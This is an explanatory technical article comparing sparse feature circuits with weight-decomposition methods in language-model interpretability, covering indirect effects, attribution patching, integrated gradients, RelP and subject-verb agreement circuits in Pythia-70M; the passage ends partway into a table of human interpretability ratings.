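# Sparse feature circuits compared with methods that decompose a model's weights

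## What it means to trace a behaviour to a part of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. People design the training procedure, but they don't choose the numbers it produces inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a model's internals produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field.

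In much of this work, a researcher picks a behaviour, such as putting a singular verb after a singular noun, and looks for the part of the network responsible for it. Researchers largely agree that they can measure responsibility by changing the part and seeing what happens to the output, but they agree much less about what the parts are. One family of methods, which includes sparse feature circuits, looks for them in the quantities a network computes as it processes a text. Another looks for them in the weights, the stored numbers the network uses to compute those quantities.

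### Weights, activations and layers

A model's weights are the stored numbers that training sets and that the model then uses for every text. Together they form one long list called the parameter vector, so any change to the weights is a direction in a very large space. Activations are the numbers, usually grouped into vectors, that the model computes while processing a particular input. The same weights produce different activations for "The teacher" and "The teachers". A model that has learned English grammar then assigns more probability to "is" after the singular noun and to "are" after the plural one.

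Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a vector looked up for that token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply a sum:

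stream after layer L = starting vector + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask what each term contributes.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes how strongly to weight that position and every earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the current position. In "The teachers near the car are", the model has to predict the verb from the position of "car", and only attention can carry the information that the subject is plural from "teachers" to that position.

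MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the stream by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of σ are the layer's neurons, though much of the literature uses "neuron" more loosely for any coordinate of an activation vector.

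### Interventions and the indirect effect

An activation that differs between "The teacher" and "The teachers" may not affect which verb form the model predicts, because a network can carry information that no later layer uses. To test whether it does, researchers run the model on one input, replace the activation with another value, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the outputs. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace this practice to causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

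The comparison needs a single number to measure. For the verb, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the difference between two log-probabilities:

m(x) = log P("are" | x) − log P("is" | x)

This is negative when the model favours "is" and positive when it favours "are". Now let x be "The teacher", let a be one node in the network (a neuron, say), and let a_patch be the value that node takes on "The teachers". The indirect effect of the node is

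IE = m(x with a set to a_patch) − m(x)

In an invented example, a model given "The teacher" assigns "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" 0.02, so m is log(0.02/0.60), or about −3.4. Overwriting one neuron's activation with its value on "The teachers" changes the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.15 and raises m to about −0.7, so the neuron's indirect effect is about 2.7. If replacing the whole input with "The teachers" would raise m to +3.4, overwriting this neuron alone produces about 40 per cent of that change. The effects of different nodes need not add up to the whole change, because one node may lie downstream of another, so that the same influence is counted in both, and because nonlinear steps make nodes interact.

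Conventions vary between papers. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) reports the relative change in the ratio of the two probabilities. For a single prompt, this equals e^IE − 1, so the value for the invented neuron above would be 14. Calculating the effect exactly takes at least one extra run of the model per node, so researchers studying very many nodes approximate it using gradients.

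Often there is no natural partner sentence to take a value from, or the researcher only wants to know whether a part matters at all. The researcher then ablates the part, which means setting it to zero or to its average over a reference collection of texts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that using zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a node's usual value as if it were a constant. Averaging keeps whatever is constant across the reference texts and removes what varies, so the result depends heavily on the choice of texts. For example, averaging a neuron over equal numbers of singular and plural subjects removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural but keeps the information that a noun is present, whereas averaging over only plural subjects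 keeps both the noun and plural information.

### The trouble with heads and neurons

Researchers first applied this kind of scoring to units built into the architecture, such as neurons and attention heads. Mueller and colleagues credit a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues with popularising causal scores for these units. Finlayson and colleagues then applied the method to subject-verb agreement, replacing one neuron's value at a time with the value it would have had if the subject were switched between singular and plural. They found two patterns in GPT-2. When the verb directly follows its subject, the neurons' effects keep growing towards the top layers, but when anything comes between them, even a single adverb, the effects peak at the very bottom and again in the upper-middle layers. This is good evidence that the model handles the two cases differently, and it shows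 where the difference lies. It does not go far towards explaining the difference, because the patterns summarise the top 5 per cent of neurons in each layer, or about fifty neurons in each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, and none of these neurons has a stated meaning. Attention heads gave no consistent interpretable results.

Attention heads did better on another task. Wang and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for the behaviour. The circuit contained 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

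The study by Wang and colleagues is probably the best argument for using attention heads as units, but it also exposed two difficulties. First, when they knocked out the heads that usually do the copying, other heads that normally contribute little to the answer took over. Ablating one part at a time can therefore make an important part look unnecessary. Second, the circuit includes only attention heads, even though knocking out all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The study did not examine what those layers contribute.

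A more basic problem is that heads and neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. They add that attention heads are almost always polysemantic too, and harder to interpret, because a head outputs a whole vector. If the neuron with the indirect effect of 2.7 also fired on animal names, "plural neuron" would be the wrong label, and deleting the neuron would affect how the model handles text about animals.

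### Superposition

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents a property of the input, such as "the subject is plural". At most n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles.

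*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed, in networks small enough to inspect, that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. One network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

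*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why superposition works when features seldom occur together. Three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has an inner product of −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, then reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. The negative values are interference, and a ReLU removes them, so the recovery is exact. If all three features are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel and the result is the same as if none were present.

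Shi and colleagues also calculate the error that results when two features share a single dimension with opposite signs, each present independently with probability p. Sharing causes an error only when both features are present, so the expected squared error is 2p². Giving the dimension to one feature and recording the other as always absent produces an expected squared error of p. When p is 0.01, the error from sharing is fifty times smaller.

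Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point to a simple alternative, in which a model stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and the model has enough dimensions for them. In either case, researchers need to look for the features' directions rather than at individual neurons.

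### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations in order to find such directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

The features vᵢ are a fixed dictionary of directions of length one. The coefficients fᵢ(x) measure how strongly each feature is active on this input, and b is a constant vector. The last term, ε(x), is the SAE error, the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the squared size of this error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions.

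Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on Pythia-70M, a small open model. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, 64 times the 512 dimensions of the model's residual stream. The errors still made up between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues keep the error in the circuit as its own node.

With the error included, the equation is exact, and putting its right-hand side in place of x leaves the model's output unchanged. A feature's coefficient can then play the part of the node a in the indirect effect. Overwriting fᵢ with its value from the plural sentence, and holding the other terms still, amounts to

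x → x + (fᵢ,patch − fᵢ) vᵢ

which is a shift of the activation along one direction. The intervention is needed because an autoencoder's training rewards sparse reconstruction and nothing else. A feature may be easy to name and still make no difference to the verb.

Sparse feature circuits combine these two lines of work. Earlier circuits used attention heads or neurons as nodes, and in 2023 two groups showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could find interpretable directions in language models. Marks and colleagues build circuits whose nodes are SAE features and error terms, and they score each node by its effect on the output. Their paper appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and at ICLR in 2025.

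### Activations or weights

All the units discussed so far are parts of a model's activations. The directions in an SAE's dictionary are fixed, but the SAE uses them to decompose a vector that differs for every input, and a feature circuit describes how certain quantities influence one another on certain texts. The model uses its weight matrices to produce "are" after a plural subject, and these matrices are the same for every text, so they are a natural place to look for units.

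One could study a model's weights through its features by reading a weight matrix along one feature's direction on the input side and another's on the output side, which gives a single number for how strongly the matrix connects the two. But if these directions overlap with those of other features, the number also includes the other features' connections, according to a 2025 report by Chris Olah and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review. In the report's toy models, the real connections and the interference can be of similar size, so no threshold separates them. Olah and colleagues label the report low-confidence, but it gives a reason to decompose the weights themselves instead of inferring their structure from activations.

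The weight-based methods do this in several ways. Some start from weight gradients, the directions in which the weights would have to move to change a given prediction fastest, or from the curvature of the loss. Others split the weights into parameter components that add up to the original network. The logic of intervention carries over. Write θ for the parameter vector and θ_c for one component, and the effect of ablating that component is

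m(x; θ − θ_c) − m(x; θ)

Measuring the effect of a weight component is like measuring an indirect effect, except that it involves removing part of the network instead of overwriting an activation. The same component may have a large effect on "The teachers" and none on a line of computer code, so a weight-based method still has to run the model on data to find out which components matter on which texts.

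## How a sparse feature circuit is computed

Marks and colleagues build a circuit for one behaviour from a model, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on its activations, a collection of prompts and a measure m of the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, the prompts come in pairs, with a clean prompt such as "The teacher" and a patch prompt such as "The teachers". The circuit is a graph whose nodes are the features and SAE errors with a large enough effect on m. An edge joins two nodes when one affects the other.

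The main obstacle is the number of model runs, because computing an exact indirect effect takes a separate run for every node. Much of the algorithm is a way of avoiding these runs. Even for a graph of whole attention heads and MLP layers, *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts GPT-2 small at around 10,000 edges, each needing its own run. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M cover the embeddings (the starting vectors of the residual stream) and three places in each of the six layers, which makes 19 dictionaries and about 620,000 features. Most are inactive on both prompts and can be ignored. But going by the average numbers of active features that Marks and colleagues report, about 1,860 remain per token, so a prompt of six tokens would need some 11,000 runs.

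### Putting the features into the model

A language model doesn't compute SAE features itself, so Marks and colleagues insert them. Wherever they have an autoencoder, they replace the activation x with its decomposition into features and SAE error. The model's output stays the same, but the computation now passes through the coefficients fᵢ and the error ε. Software can then calculate the gradient, or slope, of m with respect to each coefficient and error.

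Without a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat the error as a constant when it computes gradients, every feature would have a gradient of zero. The error is x − x̂, where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation x, so the activation written back is x̂ + (x − x̂), and x̂ cancels. Raising a feature's coefficient fᵢ therefore changes the error by the opposite amount, and nothing downstream changes. With the stop-gradient, raising fᵢ moves the activation along vᵢ.

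The stop-gradient makes the gradients for nodes in earlier layers inaccurate. These nodes affect m through the whole activation, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, but freezing the error leaves that part out of the gradient. Suppose, for example, that activations are one-dimensional and every autoencoder reconstructs 0.9 of its input. With the errors frozen, the slope across one autoencoder is 0.9 instead of 1, and the slope across six in a row is 0.53. Marks and colleagues correct this with a pass-through gradient, which copies the gradient from the output side of the autoencoder straight to its input side. The copy is accurate because adding the error back to the reconstruction gives the same x that went in.

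### Scoring the nodes

With the features in place, the steps are short. Marks and colleagues run the model on both prompts and store (cache) the value of every node. They then apply backpropagation, which works backwards from m through the network using the chain rule and finds the slope of m with respect to every node in one pass. Multiplying each node's slope by its change between the prompts gives the score:

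ÎE_atp = ∇ₐm (at a = a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

This method, called attribution patching, approximates the exact indirect effect with a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at the clean value in a straight line to the patch value. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of nodes.

A feature's slope is the part of the activation's gradient that lies along the feature's direction, ∇ₓm · vᵢ. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has coefficient 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and its slope is 0.8. Its score is then 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A feature for nouns in general, equally active on both prompts, scores zero whatever its slope. Pairing prompts therefore removes everything the two sentences share, so the choice of pairs largely determines which behavior the circuit describes.

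The scores at any one place in the network also obey a simple sum. The change in the activation is the sum of the changes in its parts, so multiplying by the gradient gives

∇ₓm · (x_patch − x_clean) = Σᵢ (fᵢ,patch − fᵢ,clean)(∇ₓm · vᵢ) + ∇ₓm · (ε_patch − ε_clean)

The left side is the attribution score of the whole activation. For any dictionary with an error term, good or bad, the feature and error scores add up to this same total. If the total is 3.0 and the features account for 2.4, the error node gets 0.6. With a worse dictionary, the error node might get 2.0.

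The number of nodes is an awkward measure of a circuit because an error node counts as one node, although in Pythia-70M it is a vector of 512 numbers with no stated meaning. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training programme, points out that the less an autoencoder reconstructs, the more information moves into its error node, and the fewer nodes a circuit needs to reproduce the behaviour. A circuit that relies heavily on error nodes therefore explains less than its size suggests. Leaving the error nodes out would be worse, however, because the reconstruction errors from many autoencoders accumulate and ruin the model's performance.

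### When the slope at the starting point is misleading

A straight line is a poor guide when m bends between the clean and patch values. The simplest failure involves a flat stretch. Let

m(a) = max(0, 1 − a), with a_clean = 2 and a_patch = 0

At the clean value, a = 2, m is 0, and at the patch value, a = 0, it is 1, so the true effect is 1. But the slope at a = 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives 0 × (0 − 2) = 0. The node would drop out of the circuit even though it accounts for the entire change in m. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives this as the reason for distrusting the first-order score wherever the gradient is close to zero.

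Integrated gradients, the method that Marks and colleagues use in their experiments, takes the slope at several points on the way from one value to the other and averages them:

ÎE_ig = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm (at a = α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here N is 10 and α runs from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In the example, this means measuring the slope at a = 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The slope is −1 at the five points below a = 1 and 0 at the other five, counting the corner at a = 1 as flat, as standard software does. The average slope is −0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the true effect, 1.

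The preprint by Marks and colleagues gives the formula as a sum, without the 1/N, which would make the score in this example 10. The ICLR version uses the average. Making every score ten times larger would not change how the nodes rank, but it would greatly change which ones pass a fixed threshold.

With infinitely many steps, the average would be exact for a node changed on its own, because adding up the slope along a line gives the total change. Ten steps usually leave a small error. If the clean value in the example had been 1.5, seven of the ten points would have fallen on the sloping part and the score would have been 1.05.

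The extra accuracy takes much more computation. Moving one node along its line changes everything downstream of it, so nodes can share a run only if none of them feeds into another. The additional computation therefore grows with the number of steps multiplied by the depth of the network. In Pythia-70M the attention and MLP layers run in parallel, leaving thirteen stages in series. Ten steps at each stage take about 130 forward and backward passes per pair of prompts, which is manageable for a model with 70 million parameters. *Beyond Patching* describes a faster variant that moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, so that all nodes share the same few runs. But each of those runs changes every node at once, so the average no longer converges on the effect of changing one node alone.

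### Averaging over prompts and applying the node threshold

A circuit is supposed to describe a behaviour on many prompts, so Marks and colleagues average each node's score over the dataset. Their agreement prompts follow templates in which the subject is always at the same position, so they treat the same feature at two positions as two nodes with separate scores. In ordinary text, a given position can hold any token, so they add up a feature's effects over all positions in each example before averaging over examples, and each feature appears in the circuit only once.

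Summing a feature's scores across token positions can hide effects with opposite signs. Suppose a feature for plural nouns scores +1.2 at the subject and −0.3 at another noun nearer the verb. The separate scores show that the feature helps at the subject and interferes at the other noun, but the sum is just 0.9. Averaging over examples can hide effects in the same way. A node that scores +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest averages to zero.

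A node stays in the circuit if the absolute value of its average score exceeds the node threshold, T_N. Using the absolute value keeps nodes that push the model towards the wrong answer as well as those that push it towards the right one. For the published agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, the threshold was 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the sentence structure. When m is a difference in log-probabilities, an effect of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities by about 1.1. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google, the thresholds ranged from 0.073 to 0.5. Marks and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand so that they could label every node. The size of a published circuit therefore partly reflects how much labelling people were willing to do.

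Thresholding also keeps or discards each node based on its individual effect. Suppose m = min(1, a + b), where nodes a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the patch prompt. Patching either node alone leaves m at 1, but patching both lowers it to 0. Each node's individual effect is therefore zero, so thresholding discards both even when the effects are computed exactly. Language models contain backups of this kind, such as the attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying a name when the usual heads are missing.

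*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaces the threshold with a learned mask. An optimiser selects features jointly, searching for a small set with which the model still performs the task. The experiments use four autoencoders on the residual stream, spaced about ten layers apart, and no error nodes. They measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. On every task in the paper, the masks reached higher faithfulness with fewer features than integrated gradients. The gap was small for subject-verb agreement and large for predicting the output of a Python dictionary lookup, where integrated gradients never recovered half of the model's performance.

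This is good evidence that features need to be chosen together, at least on the harder tasks. However, the comparison somewhat favours the mask, because it is trained to match the model's performance, which faithfulness also measures. When the whole circuit was removed from the model, both methods brought performance close to zero, and integrated gradients sometimes came slightly closer. The mask also gives no effect size for each feature. With so few autoencoders, it shows what information the model needs at certain depths but not where the model computes it.

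### Scoring the edges

Once the node threshold has selected the features and errors, the next step is to find which of them affect which others. This is easy in a graph of whole heads and layers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the standard formula, which multiplies the change in the upstream component's output by the slope of m with respect to the downstream component's input. No other factor is needed, because whatever the upstream component adds to the residual stream reaches that input unchanged.

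Between two features there is another factor, because a change in the upstream feature u has to pass through part of the network, and then through an autoencoder, before it changes the downstream coefficient d. The score multiplies three things:

ÎE(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d (intermediate nodes held fixed) · (u_patch − u_clean)

From right to left, these are the change in u between the prompts, how much d changes per unit of u, and how much m changes per unit of d.

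The intermediate nodes must stay fixed because u can often affect d by several routes. A feature in the residual stream affects the stream one layer later both directly, because the stream carries it forward, and through the MLP in between. The route through the MLP already has its own edges, so including it in the direct edge would count it twice.

Suppose that raising u by 1 raises d by 3.5 in total, of which 1.5 runs through an intermediate feature k. Raising d by 1 raises m by 4, and u differs by 0.5 between the two prompts. The direct edge scores

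4 × (3.5 − 1.5) × 0.5 = 4

Using the total slope would give 4 × 3.5 × 0.5 = 7.

To make this correction, the preprint starts with the total slope and, for each intermediate node k, subtracts the slope from u to k times the slope from k to d. The ICLR version applies a stop-gradient to all the intermediate nodes, so backpropagation returns only the direct slope of 2. The two methods agree as long as the intermediate nodes don't affect one another. If u acts on k₁, k₁ on k₂ and k₂ on d, that route goes through both nodes, so the subtraction removes it twice. This problem doesn't arise in Pythia, where the attention and MLP parts of a layer don't affect each other, but it would in a model whose MLP input includes the attention output from the same layer.

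Some edges end in an SAE error, which has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M. Finding the slope of each coordinate with respect to u would take 512 backward passes. Marks and colleagues instead compute the gradient of m with respect to the error, treat that gradient as a constant, take its dot product with the error, and backpropagate from the result. This gives the product of the gradient and the slopes in two backward passes.

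An edge stays in the circuit if the absolute value of its average score exceeds the edge threshold, T_E. In the agreement circuits, T_E is about a tenth of the node threshold, T_N, for instance 0.01 when T_N is 0.1.

The evidence for the edges is weaker than for the nodes. The formula uses slopes at the clean values only, and the Pythia autoencoders compute their coefficients with a ReLU, which is flat for inactive features. An edge into a feature that is inactive on the clean prompt therefore scores zero, even if patching the upstream node would switch that feature on. If the dataset mixes clean prompts with singular and plural subjects, a feature for grammatical number will be active on only some of them. Edges into that feature will get a score from those prompts, but the score will be too low. Marks and colleagues also checked their approximation only for node effects, and their faithfulness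 test ablates nodes but not edges, so the arrows in their diagrams are estimates that they haven't tested by cutting the connections.

### Prompts without a partner

Some inputs have no obvious partner that differs in one respect, such as a biography that a classifier labels "nurse" or a stretch of web text that ends in a comma. For these, Marks and colleagues use the input alone and set the patch value to zero, so the attribution patching formula becomes −a · ∇ₐm. The measure m is usually the negative log-probability of the correct answer, in which case a positive score means that removing the node makes the correct answer less likely.

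Zero is a more reasonable value for a feature than for a neuron, because most features are inactive on most inputs and later layers usually operate without them. For example, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies ten-step integrated gradients to features with zero as the baseline in every experiment.

Changing the patch value also changes what the circuit describes. With paired prompts, a feature that is equally active on both scores zero. With a single prompt, any active feature can get a nonzero score, including those that only indicate that the text is English or that a noun has just appeared. The circuit then covers whatever is needed to produce the model's answer, which is usually much more than what makes that answer more likely than a particular alternative.

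### How accurate the estimates are

Marks and colleagues compared the estimated effects with exact ones on 30 prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Attribution patching was accurate for features and errors in most of the network. It underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and early residual stream, where integrated gradients greatly improved the estimates.

Estimates were less accurate in earlier work on larger units. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for edges between model components and found an R² of only 0.27, with estimates typically about twice the true size. For the worst outliers, m changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the starting slope predicted too large an effect. The flat stretch in the earlier example caused the opposite error. The estimates may be more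 accurate for features partly because patching one feature usually moves the activation only a short way, and a straight line fits a curve best over short distances.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the low cost of attribution patching and replace the slope. Their method, relevance patching, borrows its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The score is still a change in activation multiplied by a coefficient from a single backward pass, but the pass treats certain parts of the network as constants:

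- The normalisation steps divide an activation by a measure of its spread. RelP holds the divisor fixed.
- GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies its input z by a factor Φ(z) between 0 and 1. RelP holds the factor fixed, so the coefficient is Φ(z) and not the true slope of the curve.
- Some models multiply two signals together in their MLPs. RelP gives each signal half of the credit.

To test this, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped within each pair. They computed the exact effects of patching whole components in eight models and correlated them with the two estimates. The table gives the correlations for five of the models to two decimal places, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

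| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small. The largest gains were for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 large, attribution patching's estimates for the MLPs were almost unrelated to the true effects, while RelP's tracked them closely. The results were much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which is a reason for caution about using either estimate on models of that size or larger.

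RelP doesn't correct every error the gradient makes. For a ReLU, holding the factor fixed gives the same coefficient as the ordinary gradient, so RelP also scores the node at zero in the example with m(a) = max(0, 1 − a). With a GELU instead, the true effect is still 1. Attribution patching gives −0.17, which has the wrong sign, RelP gives 0.32, and ten-step integrated gradients gives 1.12. RelP is more accurate than the plain gradient in this example, but much less accurate than integrated gradients, which takes more compute.

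RelP and integrated gradients came out closer on feature circuits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the Pythia-70M autoencoders of Marks and colleagues to build agreement circuits from 300 prompts, with RelP and with ten-step integrated gradients. The circuits were about equally faithful on another 100 prompts. RelP did somewhat better for circuits of neurons, and for feature circuits without the attention and MLP errors. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, so it looks like the better choice for larger models, provided someone has worked out suitable rules for the architecture.

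Estimated effects can correlate highly with the true effects and still lead to a different circuit, because correlation ignores scale. If every estimate were three times too large, the correlation would be perfect, but many more nodes would pass a fixed threshold. Circuits from different scoring methods are therefore easier to compare at the same number of nodes than at the same threshold.

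## Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues first tried the method on subject-verb agreement, where the right answer is always clear and changing one word reverses it. Finlayson and colleagues had built templates for six sentence structures, and Marks and colleagues adapted four of them. The table gives an example of each, with the correct verb first.

| Structure | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
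|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

In the first two structures, the verb comes straight after its subject. In the other two, a second noun comes between them, and a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "The athlete that the managers like do". Marks and colleagues left out the two structures that put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The kids gently admire". This omission is unfortunate because a single adverb was enough to change the pattern of effects that Finlayson and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

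Each prompt, such as "The secretary near the cars", has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reuse the benchmark and report that it has 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 held-out pairs for testing it. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cover the embeddings and, in every layer, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For comparison, Marks and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on neurons, by which they mean the individual coordinates of the same activation vectors. Neuron circuits have no error nodes because the activations don't have to be reconstructed.

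### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues ablate every node outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. They set each ablated node to its average value at that token position. The score is

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the average of the measure when only the circuit works normally, m(M) is its average in the full model, and m(∅) is its average when the circuit is empty, so that every node is ablated.

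Here m is the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, though the opposite sign gives the same faithfulness score because it cancels. For example, the full model might average 3.5, typically favouring the right verb by about 33 to 1. The average might be 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.3, or odds of about 10 to 1, with only the circuit working. The faithfulness would then be (2.3 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.6. The score can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out nodes that push towards the wrong verb, and it can fall below 0.

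The baseline m(∅) affects what the faithfulness score measures, because averaging removes only what varies across the prompts. All the prompts in a dataset follow one template, so even the empty circuit has the information that the second word is a noun and that a verb comes next. The score therefore measures how well the circuit handles singular and plural when the sentence structure is already given. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested published circuits and found that small changes in the ablation procedure could change the scores substantially. A faithfulness of 0.6 is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with other scores from the same procedure.

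Marks and colleagues also start the test at layer 2, the third of the model's six layers. Nodes in the early layers mostly respond to particular words, and the held-out prompts contain different words from those used to find the circuit, so there is no reason to expect those nodes to carry over. This choice is reasonable, but it leaves the first two layers of every circuit untested.

To test completeness, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit, leave everything else alone, and calculate the faithfulness of what remains. The ideal score is 0, which would mean the model can't do the task without the circuit. If m falls to 0.8 in the example above, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/3 = 0.1.

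A circuit can get a perfect completeness score of 0 while missing a necessary node. Suppose the behaviour depends on node A passing information to node B, with no other route. Ablating A alone destroys the behaviour, so a circuit containing only A scores 0. The faithfulness test reveals that B is missing, because the circuit does nothing when B is ablated. The two tests therefore need to be read together, and later researchers have devised stricter ones.

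### Features against neurons

Averaged over the four structures, feature circuits of about 100 nodes (the preprint gives "less than 100") recover most of Pythia-70M's performance, while neuron circuits need around 1,500 nodes to recover half. In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits need about 500 nodes to recover most of the performance, and neuron circuits need 50,000 to recover half. In the completeness tests, ablating a few nodes from a feature circuit eliminates Pythia's performance on the task, even with every SAE error left in place, whereas hundreds of neurons must be ablated for the same effect.

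Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of the four structures and got much the same numbers for Pythia-70M. They used the same autoencoders, so their result confirms the measurement but doesn't test whether another set of autoencoders would do as well.

The gap between features and neurons is large, but the neurons were a weak baseline. They included coordinates of attention outputs and the residual stream, which have no special status in the model's computation. Arora and colleagues later found that the neurons inside the MLPs, which do have a special status, give circuits about as small as those made of features.

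### The SAE errors

Marks and colleagues accept that counting each SAE error as a single node makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they repeated the test without the errors. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited harm, but removing the residual-stream errors as well severely damaged the model and kept faithfulness low no matter how many features a circuit contained. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same.

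The share of variance an autoencoder misses is a poor guide to how much its errors affect the model. Marks and colleagues put the errors at 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, although their own table shows the attention autoencoder in layer 4 missing 17 per cent. When they replaced that attention output with its reconstruction, the model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.01. The residual-stream autoencoder in layer 3 misses just 4 per cent of the variance, but replacing the stream with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.58, the largest increase for any of the autoencoders.

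The likely reason is that the residual stream is a sum, and each attention or MLP output is only one term in it. If one term is slightly wrong, the others still get through, but whatever an autoencoder drops from the stream itself is missing for every later layer. The small part of the stream that the features don't capture evidently contains a lot that the model needs, including something it needs for agreement.

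### How people rated the features

The case for features depends on people being able to understand them. Marks and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Raters saw the tokens on which a unit was most active, the predictions that changed most when it was ablated, and example passages shaded to show its activity. They wrote a short description of the unit before scoring it. The units were either chosen at random or taken from the 30 with the largest estimated effects on a task. The tasks were agreement across a relative clause and guessing a person's occupation from a biography.

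| Where the units came from | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
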